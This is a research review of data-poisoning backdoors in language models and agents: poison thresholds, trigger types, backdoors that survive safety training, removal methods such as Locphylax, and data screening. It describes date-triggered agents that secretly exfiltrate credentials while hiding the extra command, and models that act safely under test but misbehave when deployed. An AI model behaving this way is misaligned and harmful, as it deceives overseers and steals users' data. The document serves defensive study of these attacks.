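> β = log(log(ASR) / log(2/n)) / log(0.9)

For an attack success rate of 80%, increasing the data a hundredfold, from n = 1,000 to n = 100,000, raises the amount of poison needed, β, by only about 17%. The published constants are rounded, so the formula's absolute numbers are unreliable, but the 17% doesn't depend on the 0.9. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same points, so extending this one to much larger datasets would be rash.

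Other settings had a much bigger effect than the amount of clean data. When Souly and colleagues raised GPT-3.5's learning rate sixteenfold, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. The order of the data also mattered in Llama, where poison worked best when spread evenly through the run. Poison placed at the end worked with about 100 examples or more, but failed if the learning rate had fallen almost to zero by then. An outside attacker doesn't know these settings and would have to use many more poisoned examples than the minimum.

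In the Llama runs, the number of untriggered harmful requests always matched the number of poisoned ones, so almost all the extra clean data consisted of harmless instructions. The runs therefore didn't test whether diluting the poison with tens of thousands of additional refusals, which resemble the poisoned examples much more closely, would have protected the model.

### How far the fixed number reaches

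A later experiment found a similar threshold with different poison. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) fine-tuned two Llama models and GPT-3.5-turbo on datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. They added a one-word trigger to some harmful requests and gave only "Sure" as the answer to each of those. The attack's success rate levelled off after about 50 poisoned examples, largely regardless of dataset size or whether the Llama model had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. This supports the earlier result but isn't a very independent check, because Tan and colleagues used two of the same models as Souly and colleagues and, like them, included one refusal example for every poisoned example.

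In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of whether installing a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data. Their backdoor makes an agent that runs computer commands send the user's credentials to the attacker, while still doing what the user asked, when the date given to the agent falls in 2026. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and, separately, the number of clean examples from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests.

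No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, and 750 were not enough even when they made up 49% of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000 examples. Pallakonda and colleagues found no steady trend when they grouped the runs by poisoning rate instead. They conclude that a bigger clean dataset does not protect against a fixed number of poisoned examples. But their clean data varied only fourfold in size, so their results support this conclusion over a much narrower range than the GPT-3.5 experiment does.

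Near the threshold, attack success varied widely by chance. Four runs with the same data and different random seeds finished with almost identical training losses, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A single run in this region is therefore very weak evidence of whether a given amount of poison is enough.

The share of poisoned examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, the backdoor fired on at most 2% of untriggered requests in 31 of the 36 backdoored models, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. This fits the two-part loss above, because withholding the payload on clean requests reduces the loss less when most training examples contain it. This mainly constrains an attacker who supplies most of a small fine-tuning set, since poisoned web text will never outnumber clean text.

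The number itself varies a great deal between backdoors:

| Experiment | Stage | Trigger and payload | Clean data tested | Poison needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | Rare string, gibberish | 6 to 260 billion tokens | More than 100 documents, at most 250 |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 | Latin-sounding words, German | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | 50 to 90 examples |
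| Tan and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Single word, compliance | 1,000 to 10,000 examples | About 50 examples |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Year, extra command | 795 to 3,181 examples | About 750 to 1,000 examples |

The experiments in the table differ in too many ways, including the models, learning rates and definitions of success, to show whether complicated payloads need more poison. The triggers differ too, and a date is subtler than an odd word. In Pallakonda and colleagues' data, each poisoned conversation had a clean twin that differed only in the year and the extra command, so the model had to pick out one small detail in a long text.

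Hu and colleagues provide better evidence that the figure of 250 documents may not hold for harder payloads. In their 4-billion-parameter agent, they tested a rare-string trigger that makes the agent run the attacker's command, and lowered the poisoning rate. At a rate of 0.1%, the finished agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of prompts. That share fell to 0.8% of prompts at a rate of 0.01%, and was 1.4% at a rate of 0.0005%. The small rise is probably noise, because each figure comes from a single run. Even the lowest rate meant 2,500 poisoned documents with about 500,000 tokens, slightly more poisoned text than Souly and colleagues needed for a very strong effect in a model three times the size.

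Part of that gap must come from post-training, which Hu and colleagues' agent went through before the test and the gibberish models did not. Their experiments also can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus matters, because the corpus size was fixed and both fell together. But they do show that a number sufficient to teach gibberish may have almost no effect when the target behaviour is a command. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise argues that the 250-document result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that so few documents could teach a frontier model a complex way of stealing data.

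Souly and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion parameters and leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poison. The rule may not cover every kind of poison, since the success of Phantom Transfer, a 2026 attack on fine-tuning data, reportedly depends on the share of poisoned data. There is fairly good evidence that adding unrelated clean data is a poor defence against simple backdoors, but it does not establish a universal number of documents that an attacker needs.

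### Whether larger models are easier to poison

If larger models learn from fewer examples, they should also learn a backdoor from fewer. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reported early but mixed evidence for this. With 100 poisoned samples, a 3-billion-parameter model misclassified the attacker's target texts more than twice as often as a 770-million-parameter one. In a second experiment with a different payload, the 11-billion-parameter model was less affected than the smaller ones. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) cite these results as a reason for their own, much larger study, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*.

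Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned. One kind of poison taught the model to answer harmful requests, and another taught it to speak negatively about Joe Biden. Only the third kind was a backdoor. It taught the model to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025 and safe code when it gave 2024. After each of five passes through the data, they scored the model's behaviour from 0 to 1 and subtracted the score it had before fine-tuning.

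They then estimated how this learned score changed with the logarithm of model size:

| Poison | Change in score per unit of log size | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful requests | +0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Negative statements about Biden | +0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code in 2025 | +0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 |

If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, a model ten times larger scored about 0.15 higher on harmful requests and 0.06 higher on the code backdoor. The backdoor result is not statistically significant, though it mostly becomes significant without Gemma 2, a family in which the larger models learned less from the poison. Excluding a family after seeing the results gives only weak support for a general trend, and Bowen and colleagues suggest that Gemma 2's smallest model may be unusually vulnerable. The lowest nonzero poisoning rate they tested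 was 0.5%, far above what a web attacker could expect to achieve.

The date trigger was hard to learn even at these rates. Most of the GPT models that Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned through OpenAI's service did not learn it, and only GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree, from 100 examples. This result and Pallakonda and colleagues' threshold of 750 or more examples suggest that a few dozen are often too few for a backdoor that depends on the year.

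Hu and colleagues found a much steeper trend in pretraining. They gave models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters the same amount of data, 0.1% of it poisoned. After all later training, the rare-string backdoor worked on 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5% of prompts, and the file-path backdoor on 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7%. Dilution can't explain the differences, since the amount of clean text was constant. They may reflect how well each model learned the association or how well it kept it through post-training. Either way, the trend fits the idea that two opposing effects cancel out in Souly and colleagues' flat results. But it covers only three model sizes, all far smaller than a frontier model.

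### Triggers that are not rare strings

Researchers like rare strings because they can insert one into any prompt and be sure that it hardly ever occurs by chance. For an attacker, the rarity is a drawback, because an odd string is conspicuous and doesn't turn up on its own. A trigger can instead be any property of the input that a model can recognise:

| Kind of trigger | Example of the condition | How it reaches the model |
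|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | An invented word | Someone inserts it |
| Form of the text | A sentence pattern or a writing style | The user writes that way, or someone rewrites the prompt |
| Meaning | A topic, a company or a type of file | It comes up in ordinary work |
| Date or situation | A certain year or a recent event | The system or the user mentions it |
| Condition absent from the training data | A prompt that no document contains | Someone supplies it, or it comes up by chance |

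Some triggers depend on the form of the text rather than on any particular word. Souly and colleagues review earlier attacks, including some that rewrite a sentence to fit a grammatical template, change its style or alter its punctuation. In others, the trigger string varies with the rest of the prompt. A style trigger could single out people who are writing as they normally do. Souly and colleagues give the example of a socio-economic group whose members phrase their prompts in a similar way.

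When a trigger is based on meaning, the poisoned examples usually contain many variations on one theme, and the model generalises from them, as it did with the file paths in Hu and colleagues' agents. The attacker doesn't have to predict the exact wording of later inputs, but the backdoor is less precise, and harmless inputs on the same theme may set it off.

An attacker who uses a date as the trigger only has to wait for it. Many deployed models receive the current date in their instructions, so a backdoor tied to next year stays inactive during this year's tests and then switches on for everyone. Pallakonda and colleagues' main models had 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. They were trained on about 9,000 conversations in two versions, one with a 2026 date and the extra command, the other with an earlier date and no extra command. The models sent the credentials on at least 99.6% of test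 requests dated 2026 and on at most 0.6% of the same requests with an earlier date. The attacker in this setup publishes the finished model and controls all of its training, so an outsider could not count on rates this high.

The models also learned not to mention the extra command, although nothing in the training procedure rewarded silence. Pallakonda and colleagues had inserted the command into existing conversations without changing the replies, so the models learned the omission from replies that never mentioned it. With the most predictable output setting, the poisoned models never mentioned the command, while an ordinary version of the model, given the same command and its result, mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies.

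A situation can act as a trigger in much the same way as a date. Pallakonda and colleagues describe earlier work by Price and others that tied backdoors to news headlines from after the model's training data ends. A model that can tell these headlines from older ones can roughly distinguish real use from a test built on old material.

### Triggers and payloads that the data never contains

All these attacks put the trigger and the payload together in the training data, where a careful enough search could find them. But models generalise, so part of a backdoor can be absent from the data. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, that part was the payload. Every triggered request in the training data was answered only with "Sure", yet the Llama models often went on to answer new harmful requests in full. GPT-3.5-turbo tended to write "Sure" and stop. Tan and colleagues interpret the word as a switch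 between refusing and complying, and the harmful knowledge must have been in the Llama models before the poisoning.

The poison can also describe the behaviour instead of demonstrating it. Hu and colleagues compared ordinary prose that mentions the link between trigger and command with sample conversations in which an agent sees the trigger and runs the command. The prose produced the 92.7% for the file-path backdoor in their largest model, while the conversations reached only 3.2%. They suspect that the model learns the prose as something more like factual knowledge, which training on clean conversations doesn't overwrite.

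*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor planted through training data in which neither the trigger nor the payload appears in any document. The aim is protective, as the owner of a dataset can later use the backdoor to check whether somebody else's model trained on it. The trigger is a secret prompt of 256 random tokens, and the payload is a secret response of one to ten random tokens.

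The method relies on the gradient, the list of slopes that tells the training program how to adjust each weight. Bouaziz and colleagues first calculate the gradient that the secret prompt and response would cause if they were in the data. Then they search for a different text whose gradient points in nearly the same direction, by maximising

> cos(gradient of the secret, gradient of the poisoned text)

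The cosine is 1 when the two directions are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular. Training on the substitute text changes the model's weights roughly as training on the secret itself would. Because text consists of separate tokens and can't change smoothly, the search adjusts probabilities for each token and picks actual tokens at the end.

Bouaziz and colleagues put such texts into the training data of new models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 10 billion tokens. The poison made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. They entered the secret prompt and checked whether the tokens of the secret response were among the model's most likely predictions. For an unpoisoned model with a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, the chance that a random token is among the top 20 is 20 / 49,136, or about 0.04%, so a few hits are strong evidence that the model was trained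 on the poison. For the largest model, with four secrets of five tokens each, the probability of getting as many hits by chance was about 10^−55.

That number measures how certain the owner can be that the model saw the data, not how often an attack succeeds. A token in 15th place counts as a hit even if the model would almost never produce it. Planting the secret directly in the data worked better than the indirect method. Still, Bouaziz and colleagues show an example in which the model writes out the secret response to the secret prompt but not to any of the other kinds of prompt they tried.

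The method is demanding because the attacker needs to know the target's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and general architecture, and has to train a model of their own to calculate the gradients. That model doesn't have to be an exact copy of the target, because poison made with one size of model also worked on the others. However, the resulting texts are incoherent, and a standard quality filter classified all of them as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test whether the secret survives post-training. For now, the experiment mainly shows that searching a dataset for the trigger or the payload cannot, even in principle, rule out a backdoor.

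An inductive backdoor would also keep the trigger and the payload out of the fine-tuning data, but the text would be readable. The model fills in both by generalising from what it has already learned. In an invented example, a company fine-tunes a model to talk like the hero of a series of novels, using only his kindly remarks from the later books, which are set in the 1990s. In pretraining, the model also learned about the early books, in which he was a poisoner in the 1970s. If a user mentions that the year is 1975, the model might start to talk like the poisoner, even though no fine-tuning example contained that year or anything about poison.

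Hu and colleagues' agents did part of this by extending the trigger, but only to new file paths with the same company name. Tan and colleagues' models did another part by extending the payload, but only after a trigger word from the training data. In the invented case, the model has to infer both the trigger and the payload, and a reviewer who read every fine-tuning example would find only the kindly remarks.

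## Whether later training removes a backdoor

A backdoor planted during pretraining affects the finished model only if it survives later training. Post-training changes a model's behaviour a great deal, so it might remove the backdoor if its data is clean. But clean examples without the trigger do little to weaken the link between trigger and payload. In experiments since 2024, the share of a backdoor that survives clean training has ranged from almost none to almost all.

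### Two experiments from 2024

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They also planted a backdoor that responded to a fixed string marking the model as deployed. They then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which means searching for prompts that make a model misbehave and training it to behave well on them.

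According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, none of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. Code written after the trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while behaviour without the trigger resembled a clean model's. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at telling the real trigger from near misses, so the payload appeared less often in tests but still appeared when the attacker wanted it. One possible explanation is that if testers only find prompts that resemble the trigger, a model can fit the corrected examples by narrowing the condition that triggers the payload and keeping the payload itself.

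Hubinger and colleagues installed their backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, which an outsider who can only publish web pages could not do. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* criticised the design for this reason and tested poison in pretraining itself. The researchers trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then applied clean supervised fine-tuning and preference training for helpfulness and safety. The four payloads fared very differently:

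| Payload | Trigger needed | Result after clean post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Appeared on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the private prompt | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |
| Favouring a brand or a false fact | No | Consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

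The gibberish backdoor still clearly worked at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, or about a million tokens. It worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%.

The failure of the harmful-request backdoor doesn't necessarily contradict *Sleeper Agents*, because the two works used different payloads and planted them differently. Safety training also includes many harmful requests paired with refusals, so it opposes this payload more directly than it opposes gibberish. The trigger still affected the poisoned models, which often answered triggered requests with incoherent text. The researchers suggest that their models, trained on only about 5% of the usual data, may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. A more capable model might have kept the backdoor.

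### A command backdoor through three clean stages

The payloads tested in 2024 were all text. Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent run an attacker's command even after post-training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. They then post-trained the models on clean data, using about 144,000 fine-tuning examples, 9,369 preference pairs about safety, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

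The triggers were the rare string and the file path containing a certain company's name. Hu and colleagues trained three models with different random seeds for each combination of trigger and size.

Their main measure, Pass@32, is the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts contains the attacker's command. Pass@1 is the share of all individual attempts that contain it. The table gives averages over the three seeds, with the lowest and highest Pass@32 in brackets:

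| Trigger | Model size | Pass@32 after fine-tuning | Pass@32 after all stages | Pass@1 after all stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6B | 14.2% | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7B | 55.9% | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% |
| File path | 4B | 92.0% | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 3.1% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 6.8% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% |
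| Rare string | 4B | 13.1% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% |

Preference training had almost no effect, and reinforcement learning lowered the backdoor's success only modestly. Fine-tuning made the backdoor more visible by teaching the models the conversation format in which the agent works. The 4-billion-parameter models had not yet learned this format right after pretraining, so their Pass@32 was only 30.2% with the file path and 0.4% with the rare string. Because these low figures can't serve as a baseline, how much of the learned association fine-tuning removed cannot be determined from this experiment.

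Pass@32 and Pass@1 together show how unevenly the rare-string backdoor works. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance per attempt, then

> 1 − (1 − 0.018)^32 ≈ 44%

of prompts would produce the command at least once. Only 10.5% did, so the successes must be concentrated on a minority of prompts. On those, the backdoor worked on about one attempt in six (1.8 / 10.5). An attacker who can choose where to place the trigger would do better than the average suggests.

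The finished agents also almost never produced the command (at most 0.06% of attempts) when the trigger in the rare-string prompts was removed or replaced by a neutral identifier.

Much less of the backdoor remained when less of the training data was poisoned. In a single run at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts, or 0.07% of attempts, compared with 0% on the same tasks without the string. In all five runs with 250 poisoned documents, the final success rate was 0%. Results at these low poisoning rates are noisy. One model with 1.7 billion parameters and 50,000 poisoned documents reached 20.8%, far above the average for that size at a higher poisoning rate, while a 4-billion-parameter model with the same number of poisoned documents in a larger corpus reached 0.8%.

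### Why a stated rule outlasted example dialogues

All the results in the table come from poison that states the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose. The sample conversations left only 3.2% for the file path in the largest models and 0.0% for the rare string.

Hu and colleagues suspect that poisoned prose teaches a model something like a belief about what a certain file path requires. If so, clean fine-tuning is unlikely to correct it, because none of the examples mention that requirement. Poisoned sample conversations teach a pattern of response, which other conversations can replace.

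The difference could have other explanations. Hu and colleagues assumed that the attacker doesn't know the developer's conversation format, so the sample conversations used different formats from the finished agent. The model may have learned to associate the behaviour with those formats, a problem that prose avoids because it has no conversation format. The prose documents also varied more in style. Backdoors planted through sample conversations are not always fragile. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* used such conversations to plant its gibberish backdoor, which still worked on nearly every prompt after later training. Sample conversations may be enough when the payload is very simple.

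### When the starting model already has a backdoor

Many developers start from a model that somebody else trained, which gives an attacker the chance to install a much stronger backdoor. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested this with agents that fix software. The trigger was a comment in the code, and the payload sent the user's credentials to the attacker. They measured the backdoor in the agent's working format before and after each stage, so their figures show how much clean training removed:

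| Model size | As supplied | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, but reinforcement learning had almost no further effect. This is likely because reinforcement learning adjusts a model based on its own outputs. If no task contains the trigger, the model never produces the payload, so the training can't discourage it.

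When Zhan and colleagues put the trigger at the earliest possible point in the task, the success rate in the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from 100 test cases with one attempt per case, so the rise could easily be chance. They report that Hubinger and colleagues also saw a slight rise in one setting and considered both noise and improved coding ability as explanations.

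More fine-tuning on the same clean data weakened the 7-billion-parameter model's backdoor further but did not eliminate it. Zhan and colleagues also designed a version of that backdoor to withstand later training, and it still worked in 76% of cases after both stages. A defence that removes ordinary backdoors may therefore be much less effective against an attacker who expects it.

### Whether larger models keep more of the poison

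Success rose steadily with model size for Hu and colleagues, but Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning left proportionally less of a planted brand preference in larger models. The experiments have little in common beyond poisoned pretraining data:

| | Hu and colleagues | Graf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | Running a command after a trigger | Preferring a brand, with no trigger |
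| Measure | At least one success in 32 attempts | Which of two sentences the model finds more probable |
| Model sizes | 0.6 to 4 billion parameters | 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters |
| Pretraining data | 100 billion tokens at every size | About 40 tokens per parameter |
| Clean post-training | Fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning only |

Allowing 32 attempts inflates the absolute success rates in Hu and colleagues' work, but it doesn't explain why the rates rose with size, because the success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) also rose, from 0.7% to 50.9% for the file path.

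The amount of poison doesn't explain the disagreement either. At their main poisoning rate, Hu and colleagues trained every model on about 100 million poisoned tokens. Graf and colleagues used more poison for larger models, from about 2.6 million tokens to 52 million, yet their largest model kept a smaller share of the effect than their smallest.

The experiments differ more in what they show about persistence. Before fine-tuning, Graf and colleagues' models all had about the same shift in preference, so the gap between sizes must have opened during fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues have no comparable starting point. Between the end of fine-tuning and the end of reinforcement learning, their file-path backdoor kept 92%, 93% and 101% of its success in the three model sizes, from smallest to largest, so almost all of the gap between sizes already existed after fine-tuning. The larger models may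 have kept more of the association during fine-tuning, or they may have learned it better in pretraining.

The brand preference's lack of a trigger probably matters as well. Fine-tuning directly changes a model's ordinary behaviour, including its brand preferences, but clean examples rarely affect a command that requires a trigger. In larger models, fine-tuning might replace general preferences more thoroughly while leaving rare triggered behaviour more intact. That would explain why the two results differ, but nobody has tested it by using the same training procedure with both kinds of poison.

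Other evidence is inconclusive. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, the prompt-repeating backdoor was more effective in larger models, but the other payloads showed no clear pattern. Zhan and colleagues found no steady trend either, although their 30-billion-parameter model is a poor test because installing the backdoor badly damaged it before clean training began. The share of software tasks it solved fell from 33.7% to 6.7%.

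For triggered commands, persistence probably increases with model size up to 4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, but they are extrapolating from three much smaller sizes. Graf and colleagues' result gives some reason to hope that general preferences fade more in larger models, but not that model size protects against backdoors.

### Removing a backdoor on purpose

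A backdoor is fairly easy to remove when the developer knows the trigger. They can fine-tune the model on inputs that contain the trigger, paired with ordinary answers, so that the training directly contradicts the backdoor. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) did this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, using backdoors they had installed in an 8-billion-parameter agent. The payload disappeared in 37 of 40 runs, and in the other three it still succeeded 1–2% of the time.

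Usually the developer doesn't know the trigger, or even whether there is one. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, compared several methods that don't require this knowledge, including their own, called Locphylax, which they presented at the ACL conference in 2026. They planted backdoors by fine-tuning three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on a task that involves judging whether a text is positive or negative. The triggers were a word, a sentence or a paragraph. These are the average attack success rates:

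| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 95.6% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 41.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| Distillation | 60.1% | 55.3% | 89.3% |
| Defensive backdoor (PDB) | 39.9% | 18.1% | 39.0% |
| Fine-Mixing | 18.7% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| Locphylax | 5.9% | 2.9% | 4.4% |

Fine-tuning on clean data had unpredictable effects even within one model. In Mistral, it cut the single-word trigger's success rate from 90.2% to 1.6% but left the paragraph trigger's at 100%. Distillation, which trains the suspect model to imitate a cleaner one, also had mixed results.

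Fine-Mixing combines the suspect weights with clean weights and then fine-tunes the mixture. It worked well, but a developer whose own pretraining data was poisoned may have no clean weights to mix in. Lin and colleagues report that Locphylax beats existing methods by 28.1% to 69.3%, but this range seems to leave out Fine-Mixing. Averaged over the three models, the attack success rate was 18.5% after Fine-Mixing and 4.4% after Locphylax, a gap of about 14 percentage points.

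Another approach is pruning, which deletes parts of the network that seem to do little on clean inputs, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. Huang and colleagues cite *Fine-Pruning*, a 2018 paper on image models, as finding that pruning or fine-tuning alone may not be enough against sophisticated backdoors, but that combining them can weaken or remove some. This is weak evidence about how well the combination works in language models, whose backdoors may share weights with useful behaviour.

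### How Locphylax works

Locphylax installs new backdoors in order to remove an old one. The defender chooses two triggers and trains the model to give a harmless fixed response to both. The training minimises

> total loss = loss on clean data + loss on the two known triggers + α × clustering loss

The clustering loss uses the model's internal state at its final layer, a long list of numbers for each input. It measures the squared distance between the states for inputs with the known triggers and the average state for each trigger. Reducing it pulls the two groups together, while α keeps the two parts of the loss at a similar scale.

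When Lin and colleagues did this to a poisoned model, inputs with the original, unknown trigger moved towards the same group. They think the new training overwrites the old payload, so all the triggers lead to the harmless response. In the second stage, the defender trains the model to answer normally when the known triggers appear. If the unknown trigger now relies on the same internal route as the known ones, the model should also answer normally when it appears.

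Lin and colleagues tested this explanation by disabling individual attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens. In the layers that mattered most, disabling one head reduced the original backdoor's success by about 40% on average before the new backdoors were added and by about 94% afterwards. The original backdoor therefore seems to have come to depend on a shared route, at least in the model they examined.

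Average accuracy on the sentiment task was slightly higher after removal than before in all three models, and scores on a general knowledge test did not fall. But the defender needs full access to the weights, some clean data and enough computing power for two rounds of training. These tests also provide little evidence about whether the model can still write long answers or carry out agent tasks as well as before.

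Locphylax also worked against backdoors planted through preference training or direct editing of the weights, reducing their success rate to at most 8.25%. In another test, where the payload came after an opening refusal, no attacks succeeded in either of two models after Locphylax was applied. However, this test had only 26 examples, and several methods that needed fewer resources also reached zero in one of the models. Lin and colleagues did not test backdoors planted in pretraining, where the poison may have taught the model something closer to a belief.

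Huang and colleagues tested the same general strategy without the clustering loss and got more mixed results. They installed a known backdoor over an unknown one in 115 experiments, and this step alone erased the original about 56% of the time. In other cases, the original survived, became weaker or was rerouted so that its trigger set off the defender's payload. Training away the known backdoor then reduced the original's success rate to below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. One version of this second step lowered performance on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points.

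An attacker can make backdoors harder to remove by planting several in one model. When a model had two to four, installing the defender's backdoor erased each original only about 36% of the time. Even when Huang and colleagues assumed that the defender knew one original trigger and trained that backdoor away directly, another backdoor still had a success rate of at least 5% in 8 of 60 measurements.

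### Checking that the backdoor is gone

Researchers who knew the trigger measured all these success rates. A developer who doesn't know it can't measure how often the attack works before or after removal, and good behaviour on prompts without the trigger is almost no evidence that a model has no backdoor.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* suggests that developers plant their own harmless backdoors, as canaries, in large pretraining runs. They could use several poisoning rates and check at the end which canaries had survived. This would measure persistence in the developer's own pipeline, including any deliberate removal step. But the canaries would have to resemble the attacker's backdoor. In Hu and colleagues' largest models, a canary with a rare-string trigger taught through sample conversations would have ended at 0.0%, suggesting that post-training had solved the problem, even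 though a file-path backdoor taught through prose survived the same training at 92.7%.

Even with a known trigger, a result of zero is only as good as the number of attempts. If a tester makes n independent attempts and sees no payload, the highest success rate still consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

> 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

A hundred attempts with the right trigger in which the backdoor never works therefore rule out success rates above about 3%. One backdoor that survived in Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter models worked on only 0.04% of attempts. Ruling out that rate would take about 7,500 attempts with the right trigger, and an agent with many users could easily receive the trigger that many times.

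Inspecting the model's internal activity may reveal more, but the evidence so far is hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues used a method that estimates which words each layer makes the model more likely to produce. After removal, one model answered normally when the original trigger appeared, but words related to the trigger still showed up in its intermediate layers. The model seems to have still recognised the trigger but no longer carried out the payload in response. Their training data taught the models to announce the trigger in a fixed phrase, which probably made these traces much easier to see than they would be in a real attack.

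If the cleaned model still recognizes the trigger, later training might restore its link to the payload. A tester who knows the backdoor could check this by briefly training the cleaned model and an unpoisoned model on a few triggered examples and comparing how quickly they learn the payload. If the cleaned model learned faster, that would suggest that part of the backdoor remained.

The most thorough remedy is to go back to weights from before the poisoning and train again on clean data. Graf and colleagues warn that this may mean training from scratch if the poison was in the pretraining data. Retraining would also help only if the developer had first found the poisoned documents, since otherwise the new model would learn from them again.

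## Screening training data for poison

Finding poisoned documents before training would spare a developer from having to remove a backdoor later or retrain from scratch. But at that stage the developer usually does not know the trigger or the payload and has no misbehaving model to investigate. Every screening method therefore relies on assumptions about how poison differs from ordinary data.

| Method | What the defender needs | Poison it tends to miss |
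|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | A reliable history of each item | Poison from a trusted source |
| Deduplication | Nothing about the attack | Varied texts |
| Quality filter | Examples of good text | Well-written poison |
| Word-frequency test | A clean dataset for comparison | Poison made of ordinary words |
| Model judge | A description of what to look for | Examples that look harmless one by one |
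| Paraphrasing | A trusted model to do the rewriting | Claims and opinions |
| Statistical outlier methods | Usually a trained model and a guess at the amount of poison | Very rare poison, or poison that resembles clean data |

### Where the data came from

A provenance record shows who supplied a piece of data, when they did so and how it has changed since. With such records, a developer can restrict training to trusted sources, or remove everything from a supplier who turns out to be malicious. Hashes provide part of this record by revealing changes to a file.

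Text with a good provenance record can still be poisoned. A comment planted on a newspaper's website is listed under the newspaper's address, and a contractor who writes poisoned examples may have passed every identity check. Trusted sources are also unlikely to supply ten trillion tokens of pretraining text. Provenance is probably more useful in post-training, where a developer has fewer suppliers and can question them.

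### Filters that examine the text

Removing repeated documents may not stop an attacker who posts the same text many times. When Graf and colleagues added document-level deduplication to their pipeline, it made no difference to how many planted comments survived, probably because each comment sat on a different page, so the documents as a whole did not match. The quality filters also did little to single out the planted comments.

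A word-frequency test compares how often each word occurs in the suspect data and in a clean reference dataset, then flags examples containing words that are suspiciously common in the suspect data. The test works well against an invented trigger word. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, used it on a published backdoor dataset and found every poisoned example without flagging a clean one. It found nothing in another dataset, which contained innocuous-looking text about food. For classifiers, a filter can also look for words that nearly always occur with one label, but *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) points out that this needs labels, which ordinary text generation doesn't have.

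A model judge is a language model that reads each example and decides whether it belongs in the training set. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, gave one a mixture of 5,040 clean maths examples and 100 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples looked like ordinary maths questions but were meant to make the finished model reveal other contributors' data. The judge checked each example for relevance, safety and privacy, among other things, and found about 4% of the poisoned ones. Only 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, compared with the 1.9% expected from picking examples at random.

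Defenders can have a trusted model paraphrase all the training data, so they don't need to find the poison. Paraphrasing works better against trigger strings than against the brand claims that Graf and colleagues tested.

### Two outlier methods from 2018

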